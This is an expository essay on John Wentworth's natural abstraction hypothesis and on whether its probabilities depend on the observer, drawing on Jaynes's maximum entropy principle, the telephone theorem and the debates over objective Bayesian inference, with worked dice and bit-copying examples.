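# Maximum entropy, missing information and the charge that natural abstractions depend on the observer

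## Natural abstractions, locality and the need for probabilities

A natural abstraction is a short summary of some part of the world that many different minds would arrive at. The usual examples are the temperature and pressure of a gas, two numbers that summarize the motions of an enormous number of molecules. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), has developed a theory in which the structure of the physical world determines these summaries, regardless of who is observing.

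Wentworth's theory uses probabilities throughout, and physicists have long disagreed about what probabilities are. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the probabilities in statistical mechanics describe what an observer does not know. If the probabilities in Wentworth's theory are of the same kind, then his theory seems to depend on the observer, which Wentworth wanted to avoid.

### States, entropy and mutual information

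Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of bulk matter through its molecules. A *microstate* is the complete physical state of a system, which for a litre of air means the position and momentum of every molecule. A *macrovariable* is a large-scale quantity that someone can measure or control, such as pressure. A *macrostate* is the set of all microstates that share given values of such quantities. With four coins, for example, the exact sequence heads, tails, heads, heads is a microstate, and "three heads" is a macrostate containing four microstates.

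The *entropy* of a probability distribution is the amount of uncertainty that the distribution expresses. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possibilities and p is the probability of each; with logarithms to base 2 the result comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. (Thermodynamic entropy, which a laboratory works out from heat and temperature, is a different quantity.)

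*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy left in X for someone who knows Y. Two fair coins that always land on the same face have 1 bit of mutual information, and two fair coins tossed independently have 0. Entropy and mutual information have values only when there is a probability distribution over the variables.

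### The hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural. The hypothesis is that the physical world contains subsystems for which all the information relevant far away fits into a low-dimensional summary, and that people recognise these subsystems as objects, categories or concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he gave the example of a water bottle. It contains roughly a mole of particles, but six numbers specify its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

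*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the idea into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can hold the information relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions of everyday human thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

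Some version of abstractability is hard to deny, since people get by with summaries far smaller than the things they summarise. Convergence is a much bolder claim, and when Filan asked which agents would share the abstractions, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet include agents explicitly.

Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, also distinguish the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that Wentworth's mathematics describes those abstractions. Minds might well converge on concepts that the mathematics fails to pick out. The mathematical proposal is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning information that one can recover from many separate parts of a system. One can work out a spinning gear's rotation speed from any small patch of it, while the velocity of a single atom doesn't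 help one work out the velocity of an atom on the far side. But the gear's temperature T is redundant too, and so is any mixture of speed and temperature, such as ω²T, which nobody would call a natural concept. The hypothesis therefore needs the extra claim that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set.

The hypothesis is relevant to alignment because, if it is true, AI systems will tend to share concepts with people, and people could hope to find those concepts inside the systems. Few researchers work on it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates the effort at one to ten full-time positions.

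Wentworth claimed from the start that it was "pretty clear that there are 'natural' abstractions independent of any observer". He wrote this in a forum comment while he was still looking for a formal theory, in reply to a reader who doubted that a bacterium has any one set of wants and concepts and thought that people merely ascribe them for convenience. His example was the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid through the average density and momentum in each small cell of it. These averages are just enough to predict one another. The averages in one cell follow, to a good approximation, from those in the neighbouring cells and general properties of the fluid. Adding finer statistics, such as the skew of the particle speeds, may bring in a dependence on finer ones still, while leaving out the density in some cells makes the predictions for the others fail.

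It is a good example, and no person appears in it. But the equations are only approximate, and judging how good the approximation is requires a probability distribution over the molecular details they leave out. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis altogether.

### Layers around a region

Wentworth's argument that little information travels far starts from locality. Nothing travels faster than light, and things directly affect only what is next to them in space and time. Information about a region can therefore get out only through the region's immediate surroundings, then through their surroundings, and so on.

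He models this with a causal graph, a diagram that has one node for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that for someone who knows the blanket the inside gives no further information about the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) · P(outside | blanket)

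A physical example is a box that someone shuts and opens an hour later. During the hour, the contents can interact with the rest of the world only through the walls. They are also connected to what happens before and after that hour, through the state of the box when the lid closes and its state when the lid comes off.

Blankets can be nested like the layers of an onion. Between a hot toaster and a thermometer across the kitchen, the layers are shells of air. Starlight also passes through every shell on its way, even though it may seem to cross many light years in a single hop, and it arrives nearly unchanged.

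In the AXRP interview, Wentworth described the layers as nested spheres in four-dimensional spacetime, and added that any other surfaces would do. The spacing between layers doesn't matter, because his results concern only what happens as one crosses more and more of them. The layers can also run in only one direction. Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rate of everyone inside, and Wentworth agreed that different directions may then yield different abstractions. So even in the most favourable version of the theory, the information that survives depends partly on the receiver's position.

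### The telephone theorem

Wentworth named his central early result after telephone, the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. By the end, the words have usually been lost, but the rough length of the message may be preserved.

Let X₀ be the original message and X₁, X₂, … the successive layers, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. Such a sequence is a *Markov chain*, X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …. Now let f_t(X_t) = P(X₀ | X_t), the whole distribution over possible original messages given what layer t contains. In the version that Jenner, Lang and Chan proved, two things hold:

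- P(X₀ | X_t) = P(X₀ | f_t(X_t)), so f_t keeps everything in layer t that bears on the original.
- As t grows, f_t(X_t) converges in probability to a limit, f_∞.

After enough layers, the summary stops changing. Each further layer almost perfectly preserves whatever information about the original is still present, and all the rest has been lost.

The proof uses the fact that a copy of a copy cannot contain more information about the original than the first copy did. I(X₀;X_t) therefore never increases with t, and since it cannot be negative, it converges to a limit if it starts finite. So for any ε > 0, there is a layer after which the total remaining loss is less than ε bits. From that layer on, someone who knows a later layer X_{t+k} would gain less than ε bits about the original by also seeing X_t. The two layers must then give nearly the same distribution over X₀, that is, f_t(X_t) ≈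 f_{t+k}(X_{t+k}).

For a layer to lose no information at all, the equality has to hold with probability 1. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint between the layers. If the layers are snapshots of a sealed, isolated box of gas at successive times, the obvious constraints are that the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same. Collisions scramble nearly everything else. This is how he explains why a few macrovariables suffice for long-range predictions about a gas.

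The theorem is mathematically modest, since a quantity that never rises and has a lower bound must level off. It is useful as a guide to finding what matters at a distance, because it suggests searching for quantities that are preserved from one layer to the next. Part of the original information may disappear early while the rest lasts forever, so the common summary that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost needs some care.

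Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, discarding the older generation each time. Every cut has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. No single piece preserves the original length, but the average over a generation does better, because each round adds less error to it than the round before. After n rounds, the whole generation gives as much information about the original length as one measurement with error σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. If the initial uncertainty about the length was also normal with standard deviation σ, the generation carries 0.79 bits of information about it after one round, and this falls towards a limit of 0.5 bits with further rounds.

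In a real conversation, a listener who missed a word can ask for it again a week later. This doesn't break the theorem, because the speaker's memory carried the word through that week, and a proper blanket has to include that memory.

A more serious limitation is that the surviving summary need not be short. If printers reproduce a book without error, every edition contains all its characters. Most physical systems are unlike books, an empirical fact that Jenner, Lang and Chan attribute to noise and chaos as well as locality. Each step loses some information, and chaos makes the loss fast.

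### Why locality is not enough

A chain of copied bits shows how noise affects the information that distant variables share. The first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later bit is a copy of the one before it, flipped with probability e, independently at each step. After n steps the copy differs from the original with probability q = (1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2. The mutual information between the two is 1 − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

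| Copying error e | Bits left after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The graph is the same in every row: a chain of arrows in which each bit is connected only to its neighbours. For any value of e, each bit is a Markov blanket between the bits before it and the bits after it. Yet the amount of information that reaches the tenth copy ranges from all of it to none. Locality therefore limits the routes information can take but doesn't determine how much gets through.

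Any fixed error probability e strictly between 0 and 1 eventually destroys the message. With e = 0.01, about 0.013 bits remain after a hundred steps. An error probability of exactly 1 loses no information, because a reader who knows that the copier always inverts the bit can invert it back. Likewise, if the air across the room is cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount, one can correct for the difference, and only its unpredictable part destroys information.

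So the theory needs probabilities as well as a graph, and someone has to supply them. The error probability e seems to be a property of the copying machine. We could measure it by running the machine a million times and counting the mistakes, so the value 0.1 looks about as physical as the machine's weight.

The first bit is harder to treat this way. Suppose the machine and the chain stay the same, but whoever sets the first bit chooses 1 nine times in ten. Then even flawless copying transmits only 0.47 bits, because there was less uncertainty to remove. For a person who already knows the first bit, the tenth bit of the same chain transmits nothing.

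The copying errors have the same problem. Suppose the machine, with e = 0.1, logs every step at which it flips the bit. A person with the log can undo the flips and read the first bit off the tenth, so they get the full 1 bit. A person without the log gets 0.008 bits, although the ten copies are the same. Jenner, Lang and Chan attribute the loss of information over distance to the influence of variables "that we aren't tracking", and the log is such a variable.

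Jaynes ties a probability to the information someone holds, so on his reading both figures are right, each for the person with the corresponding information. A frequentist can also get both figures, by counting over all runs of the machine or only over runs with one particular log, but still has to say which count is relevant for deciding what the chain preserves.

### Four ways to depend on an observer

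The copying chain also helps to separate several things that people run together when they call a quantity relative to an observer.

A quantity is *opinion-relative* if it varies with what a person believes, even among people with the same information. Two people know only that the machine made 100 mistakes in its last 1,000 copies. One expects an error rate of 0.1 from now on, while the other has a good feeling about the machine and expects 0.01. The first calculates that 0.008 bits will reach the tenth copy, and the second calculates 0.56.

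In the disagreement over the log, by contrast, the figure is *information-relative*, meaning that it depends on the information someone has but is the same for everyone who has that information. Anyone given the log would get an answer of 1 bit.

A *means-relative* quantity varies with what an agent can physically measure and control. Suppose the machine keeps no log, but each flip leaves a scratch on the paper too fine to see with the naked eye. Only a person with a microscope can find the flips, however well others reason. Two people with identical microscopes have the same means, but they have different information if only one has looked.

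Finally, a quantity or a choice of summary is *goal-relative* if it varies with what an agent wants to predict or bring about. If one mechanic wants to know how fast a gear is turning and another wants to know whether it is too hot to touch, they will keep different summaries of the gear, even though either could have measured both its speed and its temperature.

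## The maximum entropy rule: probabilities from missing information

We have no record of a litre of air comparable to the copying machine's log. We can measure its volume, its temperature and which gases it contains, but an enormous number of microstates are compatible with those measurements. Physicists still assign a probability to each microstate, and their predictions are excellent. They usually justified these probabilities by appealing to the motion of the molecules, for instance to ergodicity, roughly the assumption that an isolated gas sooner or later passes close to every microstate its energy allows. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, argued that the calculations need no such assumption, because the probabilities describe what someone who knows only the measurements should expect.

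### Statistical mechanics as inference

The idea came from communication engineering. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, recounts how Jaynes, as a graduate student, found Claude Shannon's work on communication in the Princeton library. Shannon had looked for a measure of uncertainty about a message that would vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely possibilities, and come out the same whether a question is settled all at once or in stages. Apart from the choice of unit, only −Σ p log p meets these requirements.

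Physicists already knew the formula from J. Willard Gibbs, who in 1902 derived the standard distributions of statistical mechanics by minimizing the average of log p. This is the same as maximizing entropy, but Gibbs didn't explain why anyone should do it. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, wrote that Shannon's theorem supplied the reason, and that Gibbs had been using a general method of inference with no special connection to heat.

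On this account, physics supplies the list of possible states and their properties, and the rest is inference. In 1957 Jaynes called the result "subjective statistical mechanics" and accepted that the usual rules are justified even where experiments disagree with the results, because the results are still the best estimates anyone could have made from the information available. For Jaynes, experiments still mattered because a disagreement shows that the information was incomplete, and he thought the method was most useful when it failed in this way.

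### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the rule with a die in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, and researchers still use the problem, for example van Enk (2014) in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*. Someone has thrown a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average score was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

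Many distributions fit the report. One gives fours and fives a probability of ½ each, and another gives ones 0.3 and sixes 0.7, with all other numbers at 0 in both cases. But choosing the first means assuming that sixes never come up, and choosing the second means assuming that threes never do, and the report contains no such information. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit. Using any other, he wrote, "would amount to arbitrary assumption of information" one doesn't have (quoted in Williamson 2023, *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*).

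### Deriving the formula

Suppose there are n possibilities, and the information consists of the averages F_k of some quantities f_k. In the die problem there is one such quantity, the score, so f(i) = i and F = 4.5. The task is to maximize H = −Σ p_i ln p_i subject to

Σ p_i = 1 and Σ p_i f_k(i) = F_k for each k.

(Natural logarithms are more convenient here than bits. One natural unit is about 1.44 bits.)

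Lagrange's method turns this into a problem without constraints. One subtracts from H a multiple of each constraint, with multipliers α and λ_k to work out later:

L = −Σ p_i ln p_i − α(Σ p_i − 1) − Σ_k λ_k(Σ p_i f_k(i) − F_k)

At the maximum, a small change in any single p_i leaves L unchanged to first order. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−ln p_i − 1 − α − Σ_k λ_k f_k(i) = 0,

and therefore

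p_i = exp(−Σ_k λ_k f_k(i)) / Z, where Z = Σ_i exp(−Σ_k λ_k f_k(i)).

Dividing by Z, which physicists call the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The averages F_k determine the remaining multipliers λ_k through F_k = −∂ ln Z/∂λ_k. If there are no averages to match, the exponentials all equal 1 and every possibility gets probability 1/n.

Only one distribution that fits the constraints has the greatest entropy. If two did, a half-and-half mixture of them would also fit the constraints and would have even greater entropy, which is a contradiction.

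For the die, the formula is p_i = exp(−λi)/Z, and an average of 4.5 requires λ ≈ −0.371. Each face is then about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. The table compares this solution with some other distributions that average 4.5, including the one that minimizes Σ p², another reasonable-looking way to spread out probability.

| Distribution with average 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
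| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Smallest Σ p² | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Fours and fives only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Ones and sixes only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.611 |

A fair die has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.792, so learning the average has reduced the uncertainty by 0.178. The Σ p² rule gives similar probabilities here, but it can produce negative ones, which the exponential form can't. If the average were 5, the Σ p² rule would put the probability of rolling a one at −0.05.

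### Energy in place of the score

Now let i run over the microstates of some body, let E_i be the energy of each, and suppose that someone knows only the average energy E. The mathematics is the same as for the die, with energy in place of the score:

p_i = exp(−λE_i)/Z

This is the *canonical distribution*, which physicists use for a body at a fixed temperature. For the die, λ was negative because high scores were more common than low ones. For a gas, λ must be positive, because a molecule's energy has no upper limit and Z would otherwise be infinite.

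The multiplier λ is proportional to inverse temperature. Substituting the solution into the entropy formula gives H_max = ln Z + λE. If E changes slightly while the energies E_i stay fixed, the terms involving the change in λ cancel, leaving dH_max/dE = λ. In thermodynamics, 1/T is the rate at which the thermodynamic entropy S rises with energy at constant volume. Setting S = kH_max, where Boltzmann's constant k only converts the units, gives λ = 1/kT. λ also behaves like a temperature when two bodies exchange energy and only their total energy is known, because there is one constraint and so one multiplier, which both bodies share.

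For example, a molecule's energy increases with height in a column of nitrogen at a uniform 0 °C. According to the formula, a given molecule is half as likely to be in a thin layer 5.7 km up as in an equally thin layer at the ground. The real atmosphere thins out at about this rate, and the derivation used no facts about collisions.

*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (Shalizi, 2006) sets out an older argument for the same distribution that does not appeal to ignorance about the body's average energy. A small body is in contact with large surroundings, the total energy of the two is fixed, and all their joint microstates have equal weight. The probability of a microstate of the small body is then proportional to the number of ways the surroundings can hold the rest of the energy. The logarithm of that number falls almost linearly as the small body's energy increases, so the probability falls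 exponentially. Here the temperature is a property of the surroundings. But this argument also starts from a probability distribution, the equal weighting of the joint microstates, which has to be justified.

### Most sequences look alike

Jaynes (1979), in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, connected the die probabilities to how often the faces actually come up, which makes the probabilities easier to accept. He called this result the entropy concentration theorem.

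It rests on counting the sequences of throws that produce the same frequencies. If face i comes up N_i times in N throws, there are W = N!/(N₁!…N₆!) possible sequences. For long runs, (ln W)/N approaches the entropy H of the frequencies N_i/N, so W grows roughly as exp(NH). A small difference in entropy therefore makes an enormous difference in the number of sequences. Over 1,000 throws, the maximum entropy frequencies can arise from tens of millions of times as many sequences as the frequencies in the second row of the table, although the entropies differ by only 0.018. For the row with only fours and fives, the ratio is more than 10³⁹⁰.

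Rau, in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, derives the spread around the maximum. Near the top, entropy falls off with the square of the distance from the best-fitting frequencies, so the number of sequences falls off like a bell curve in several dimensions. With six faces and one known average, the share of sequences whose entropy is more than ΔH below the maximum is approximately

(1 + x)e^(−x), where x = NΔH.

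This share equals 5% when x is about 4.74. So for 1,000 throws with an average of 4.5, 95% of the possible sequences have an entropy between 1.609 and the maximum of 1.614. About 95% of the sequences contain between 327 and 368 sixes, and the rule gives 347. With 20,000 throws, the range of entropies is twenty times narrower.

For ordinary matter, the number of molecules replaces the number of throws, and the spread becomes tiny. Jaynes put the typical relative width at 10⁻¹² and attributed the success of statistical mechanics to this narrowness. Without such large numbers, the rule gives vague answers. In one of his examples, an impurity atom sits at an unknown site x in a crystal, and X-ray measurements have shown that cos(kx) averages 0.3. Maximum entropy then estimates sin²(kx) at 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.35, although the quantity can only lie between 0 and 1. If the measured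 average had been 0.95, the estimate would have been 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

### Equal weight for every sequence

The counting doesn't depend on anyone's state of knowledge. In *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints*, Oikonomou and Grünwald (2011) prove a version with explicit bounds for finite numbers of throws, whereas earlier proofs had mostly covered the limit of infinitely many. They stress that their setting involves no probabilities. For example, five balls can go into three labelled bins in 3⁵ = 243 ways. Each split of the form 2, 2, 1 can happen in 30 of these ways, and all five balls can go into the first bin in only 1.

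To go from "95% of the sequences" to "expect this with 95% confidence", we must also assume that every sequence of throws is equally probable. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, explicitly includes this assumption in the theorem: if we start from a uniform distribution over sequences and condition on the observed average, the frequencies will almost certainly be close to the maximum entropy probabilities.

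Giving all sequences equal weight is an odd premise for a die, since it means assuming that the die is fair and the throws are independent. Of the roughly 10⁷⁷⁸ possible sequences of 1,000 throws, about 10⁶⁹⁹ average exactly 4.5. If the premise were true, the reported average would have had a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁹, so most people would conclude that the die is loaded.

Under this premise, all sequences of 1,001 throws have equal weight, so the average of the first 1,000 makes no difference to the next throw, and each face keeps its probability of 1/6. The theorem applies only to throws within the run. Jaynes got 0.347 for a six on the next throw by treating the observed average as a constraint on the probabilities. Van Enk, following earlier critics, sees no particular reason to treat it that way. Shalizi goes further and calls the step completely unmotivated in logic or probability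 theory.

Jaynes's argument works better for a gas. Let the "throws" be the molecules in a box and the "score" of each be its energy. A sequence is now a list of the state of every molecule, which is a microstate of the gas, and the known average is the total energy divided by the number of molecules. The question is about a molecule in the box, which contributed to that average, so the argument doesn't have to extend to a new throw. The premise becomes that all microstates with the same total energy have equal weight. Physicists had long treated this as a postulate about nature, but for Jaynes it expresses the absence of any information that would favour one microstate over another.

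Someone could instead assume that the die has a fixed but unknown chance of landing on each face, and spread their belief evenly over all the possible sets of chances. This can give different probabilities, as in the simpler case of two coin tosses. Weighting all sequences equally gives two heads a probability of 1/4, while spreading belief evenly over the coin's possible chances of heads gives 1/3. The second probability is higher because a first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads.

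When Van Enk applies this to the die, a very long run that averages 4.5 gives the faces probabilities of 0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.262 and 0.342. These are fairly close to Jaynes's, but the frequencies no longer concentrate around them. The chance of a six has a standard deviation of 0.196 however long the run, because nearly any frequencies that average 4.5 remain believable. For a run that averages 3.5, the probabilities aren't even equal. Threes and fours get 0.193 each, and ones and sixes get 0.141 each. So the theorem's sharp concentration depends on how sequences are weighted as well as on the average, and the reported average doesn't determine that weighting.

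Shalizi concludes that maximum entropy works in physics because it is a shortcut for exact calculations about large samples from a uniform distribution, and that it is not justified as a general logic of inference. This criticism seems right for the die. For a gas, the shortcut and Jaynes's rule give the same numbers, and the remaining dispute is whether the equal weighting is a fact about gases or an honest way to represent ignorance.

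### When the prediction fails

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes claimed that if the information includes all the constraints actually at work in an experiment, the maximum entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely to appear. If they persistently fail to appear, the information leaves out some constraint.

Jaynes's best illustration uses real throws. The Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a die 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. As Rau recounts, sixes came up 3 percentage points more often than they would with a fair die, and threes and fours each came up more than 2 points less often. With no constraints, maximum entropy predicts equal frequencies, and under the concentration theorem the probability of so large a deviation is around 10⁻⁵⁶. Jaynes looked for physical causes. The maker had hollowed out the spots, which makes the face with six spots lighter than the opposite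 face, with one, and should raise the average score. The maker had also probably cut the cube slightly too long between the three and four faces, so that it landed on the remaining faces more often. Adding one constraint for each defect, with the averages taken from Wolf's data, raised the probability of the remaining deviation to about 2.5%. That is still below the usual 5% threshold, so the die may have had another very slight flaw.

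The constraints that made the rule work in this case were a shifted centre of gravity and a badly cut cube. The probabilities may describe someone's knowledge, but they match the frequencies only when that knowledge covers what is physically going on.

Jaynes told the history of quantum theory in the same way. By 1900, Gibbs's distributions were giving wrong heat capacities, and in his account the missing constraint was that energies come in discrete levels. However, this discovery changed the list of possible states and did not add a new average as a constraint. By Jaynes's own division between physics and inference, the mistake was in the physics.

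### Same information, same probabilities

Jaynes's basic requirement was that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same probabilities, so the word "subjective" in the 1957 paper doesn't mean that anyone may assign whatever probabilities they like. In 1968 he explained that a probability that doesn't come from measured frequencies is necessarily subjective in the sense that it describes a state of knowledge, but must still be objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on the personality of the person using it.

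Jaynes imagined a Mr. A who knows the averages of two quantities and a Mr. B who also knows the average of a third. In the die problem, Mr. A might know only that the score averages 4.5, while Mr. B also knows that half the throws are fours and half are fives, an extra constraint that Grünwald uses. Mr. A's distribution has an entropy of 1.614 and Mr. B's has 0.693, but neither has made a mistake. If Mr. A learned what Mr. B knows, he would have to adopt Mr. B's probabilities. If Mr. A's distribution had already predicted Mr. B's extra fact, the two distributions would be the same.

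Jaynes therefore required probabilities to depend on a person's information, not their opinions. Whether this requirement can always be met is disputed, particularly for continuous quantities, and Jaynes conceded in 1968 that maximum entropy alone does not settle the question.

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to develop the idea of personal probability, required only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent. Someone who would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a six comes up, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, is certain to lose 20 cents. De Finetti, like Frank Ramsey before him, showed that people avoid such guaranteed losses only if their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Williamson extends this argument to richer languages. For de Finetti, two people could hear the same report about the die and settle on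 different coherent probabilities for a six without either being wrong.

De Finetti denied that a die has real chances, and Jaynes also rejected the idea that probabilities exist in the world. But de Finetti expected people to reach agreement mainly by seeing a lot of the same evidence, while Jaynes wanted them to agree before the next throw. Jaynes attacked the personal view in the work of the American statistician Leonard Savage, and wrote that personalistic probability "belongs to the field of psychology and has no place in applied statistics".

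## Does the same information always give the same probabilities?

Jaynes's objection to the personal view works only if a body of information determines a single probability distribution. If two people can have the same information, make no mistakes and still arrive at different distributions, something besides the information has affected the result.

Maximum entropy always gives one set of probabilities for a given list of possibilities and set of averages. It is less obvious why everyone should use this rule, or why everyone with the same information should start from the same list and averages.

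### Arguments for a single rule

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, tried to derive the rule from consistency alone. They imagined someone who starts with a distribution m, learns the averages of some quantities, and moves to a new distribution p by minimizing some formula that compares p with m. They left the formula open and required only that different ways of organizing the same calculation should agree. This gave them four axioms:

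- Uniqueness: the procedure gives exactly one answer.
- Invariance: a change of coordinates, such as working with the square of a length, makes no difference.
- System independence: given separate information about two independent systems, it makes no difference whether one finds a distribution for each or a joint distribution for both.
- Subset independence: given separate information about non-overlapping groups of possibilities, it makes no difference whether one treats each group on its own or all of them together.

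They proved that any formula satisfying the axioms gives the same answers as minimizing

D(p‖m) = Σ p_i log(p_i/m_i),

the *relative entropy* of p with respect to m, which measures how far p has moved from the starting distribution. If m weights all possibilities equally, minimizing D is the same as maximizing H, so Jaynes's rule is a special case.

System independence is a large part of the argument for maximum entropy. Suppose two dice each average 4, and nobody has any information about a connection between them. Maximum entropy makes them independent. Minimizing Σ p² over the 36 pairs of faces instead creates a connection that the information doesn't support. Each die then has a 0.238 probability of a six, but this drops to 0.217 if the other die shows a six.

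The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink argued in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997) that such uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He showed that a family of rules, which maximize quantities called Rényi entropies, meets the reasonable part of the requirements. One of these rules is to minimize Σ p². If we know that the dice are unconnected, we can consider only joint distributions that make them independent, and then this rule also gives the same answer whether we treat the dice jointly or separately. To exclude it, we must assume that having no information about a connection is the same as knowing there is none. Jaynes would have accepted that assumption, but it is close to what Shore and Johnson were trying to prove.

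The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská derived the rule from principles that sound more like common sense. Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic II*, lists six. The names of the possibilities shouldn't matter, and neither should information about an unrelated subject. Learning something one already believes shouldn't change anything. If the probability of rain is known, beliefs about what happens when it rains shouldn't depend on information about dry days. If two things have no known link once a third is known, they should be treated as independent given the third. A small change in the information should make only a small change in the beliefs. For a finite list of possibilities, maximum entropy is the only method that satisfies all six. Landes points out that this justification depends on the claim that the principles are common sense.

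*Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Williamson and Landes, 2013) defends *objective Bayesianism*, a modern version of Jaynes's position. On this view, a person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, match any evidence about physical probabilities, and otherwise be spread as evenly as possible over the basic propositions the person can express. Unlike Jaynes, Williamson accepts that physical probabilities exist.

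Their argument for spreading beliefs out is that it limits losses. Suppose a person knows only that a die averages 4.5, and loses −ln p_i when face i comes up, where p_i is the probability they gave that face. Under the maximum entropy distribution, −ln p_i = ln Z + λi, which is linear in the score i, so the expected loss is 1.614 for every die that averages 4.5. Any other set of beliefs has a higher expected loss for at least one such die. For example, the beliefs that minimize Σ p² have an expected loss of 1.94 if the die shows only ones and sixes.

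This result depends on using the logarithmic loss. Williamson derives that loss from five conditions, one of which is that the loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score, a common way to grade weather forecasts, violates this condition when there are more than two outcomes, because it also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. Under the Brier score, the safest beliefs about this die are the ones that minimize Σ p². Williamson intends the logarithmic loss as a default for someone with no particular decision in mind. An agent who knows what is at stake may have reason to use another loss, and the probabilities the argument recommends would then depend partly on the agent's goals.

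### Even weights over what?

All these arguments begin with a list of possibilities and starting weights. For a die, six equally weighted faces seem natural, but the choice is harder for continuous quantities.

Suppose we know only that a particle's speed lies between 0 and 1 in some unit. With no averages to match, maximum entropy spreads the probability evenly. Spreading it evenly over speeds gives a median speed of 0.5. But kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so spreading it evenly over energies gives a median speed of √0.5, or about 0.71. The information is the same in both cases, since the speed is below 1 exactly when the energy is below its value at speed 1.

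The reason is that the continuous version of the entropy formula, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, changes when we stretch the scale on which we measure x. Jaynes's remedy was to use

H = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx,

where m is the *reference measure*, the starting weighting of the possibilities. Stretching the scale changes p and m by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The answer no longer depends on the coordinates, but it does depend on m. Shore and Johnson's invariance axiom doesn't help, because it only ensures that someone who starts with even weights over speeds gets the same answer after converting everything, including those weights, into energies.

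The probabilities can also depend on the choice of words. In an example Landes gives, a person who knows nothing and has the possibilities red and blue gives red a probability of 1/2. With the possibilities red, light blue and dark blue, red gets 1/3. Logicians call this *language dependence*. It comes from dividing some possibilities more finely than others. If "light" and "dark" also apply to red, there are four possibilities and red keeps its 1/2. Williamson states a general result of this kind: for a broad class of evidence, adding new predicates that don't appear in the evidence doesn't change the old probabilities.

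Williamson replies that languages evolve to represent the world efficiently, so a person's vocabulary is itself a kind of evidence. This is sometimes plausible, but a paint catalogue may list dozens of whites because customers are fussy about white, and its list is poor evidence about the colour of the next car to drive past.

### What mechanics can settle

There is a better reply for physical systems. Let x be a particle's position, P its momentum and E(x, P) its total energy. In classical mechanics, the particle moves according to

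dx/dt = ∂E/∂P and dP/dt = −∂E/∂x.

Imagine a small region of possible states, each moving according to these equations. The region's volume grows at a relative rate of

∂/∂x (∂E/∂P) − ∂/∂P (∂E/∂x) = 0.

The region may stretch and twist, but its volume stays the same. This is *Liouville's theorem*, and it also holds for any number of particles. Weights that are uniform over position and momentum therefore stay uniform over time.

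Even weights over kinetic energy generally don't stay even over time. When particles fall, gravity adds the same amount to all their velocities each second, which keeps an even spread of velocities even but makes an even spread of kinetic energies uneven. Someone who chose energies over velocities would have to pick a moment at which the weights were even, although they know nothing that makes one moment special.

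Liouville's measure also gives a median for the particle's speed. It is 0.5 if the particle moves along a line. In three dimensions, the momenta with speeds below v fill a ball whose volume grows as v³, so the median is the cube root of 0.5, or about 0.79. Weighting all energies equally agrees with Liouville's measure when the particle moves in a plane.

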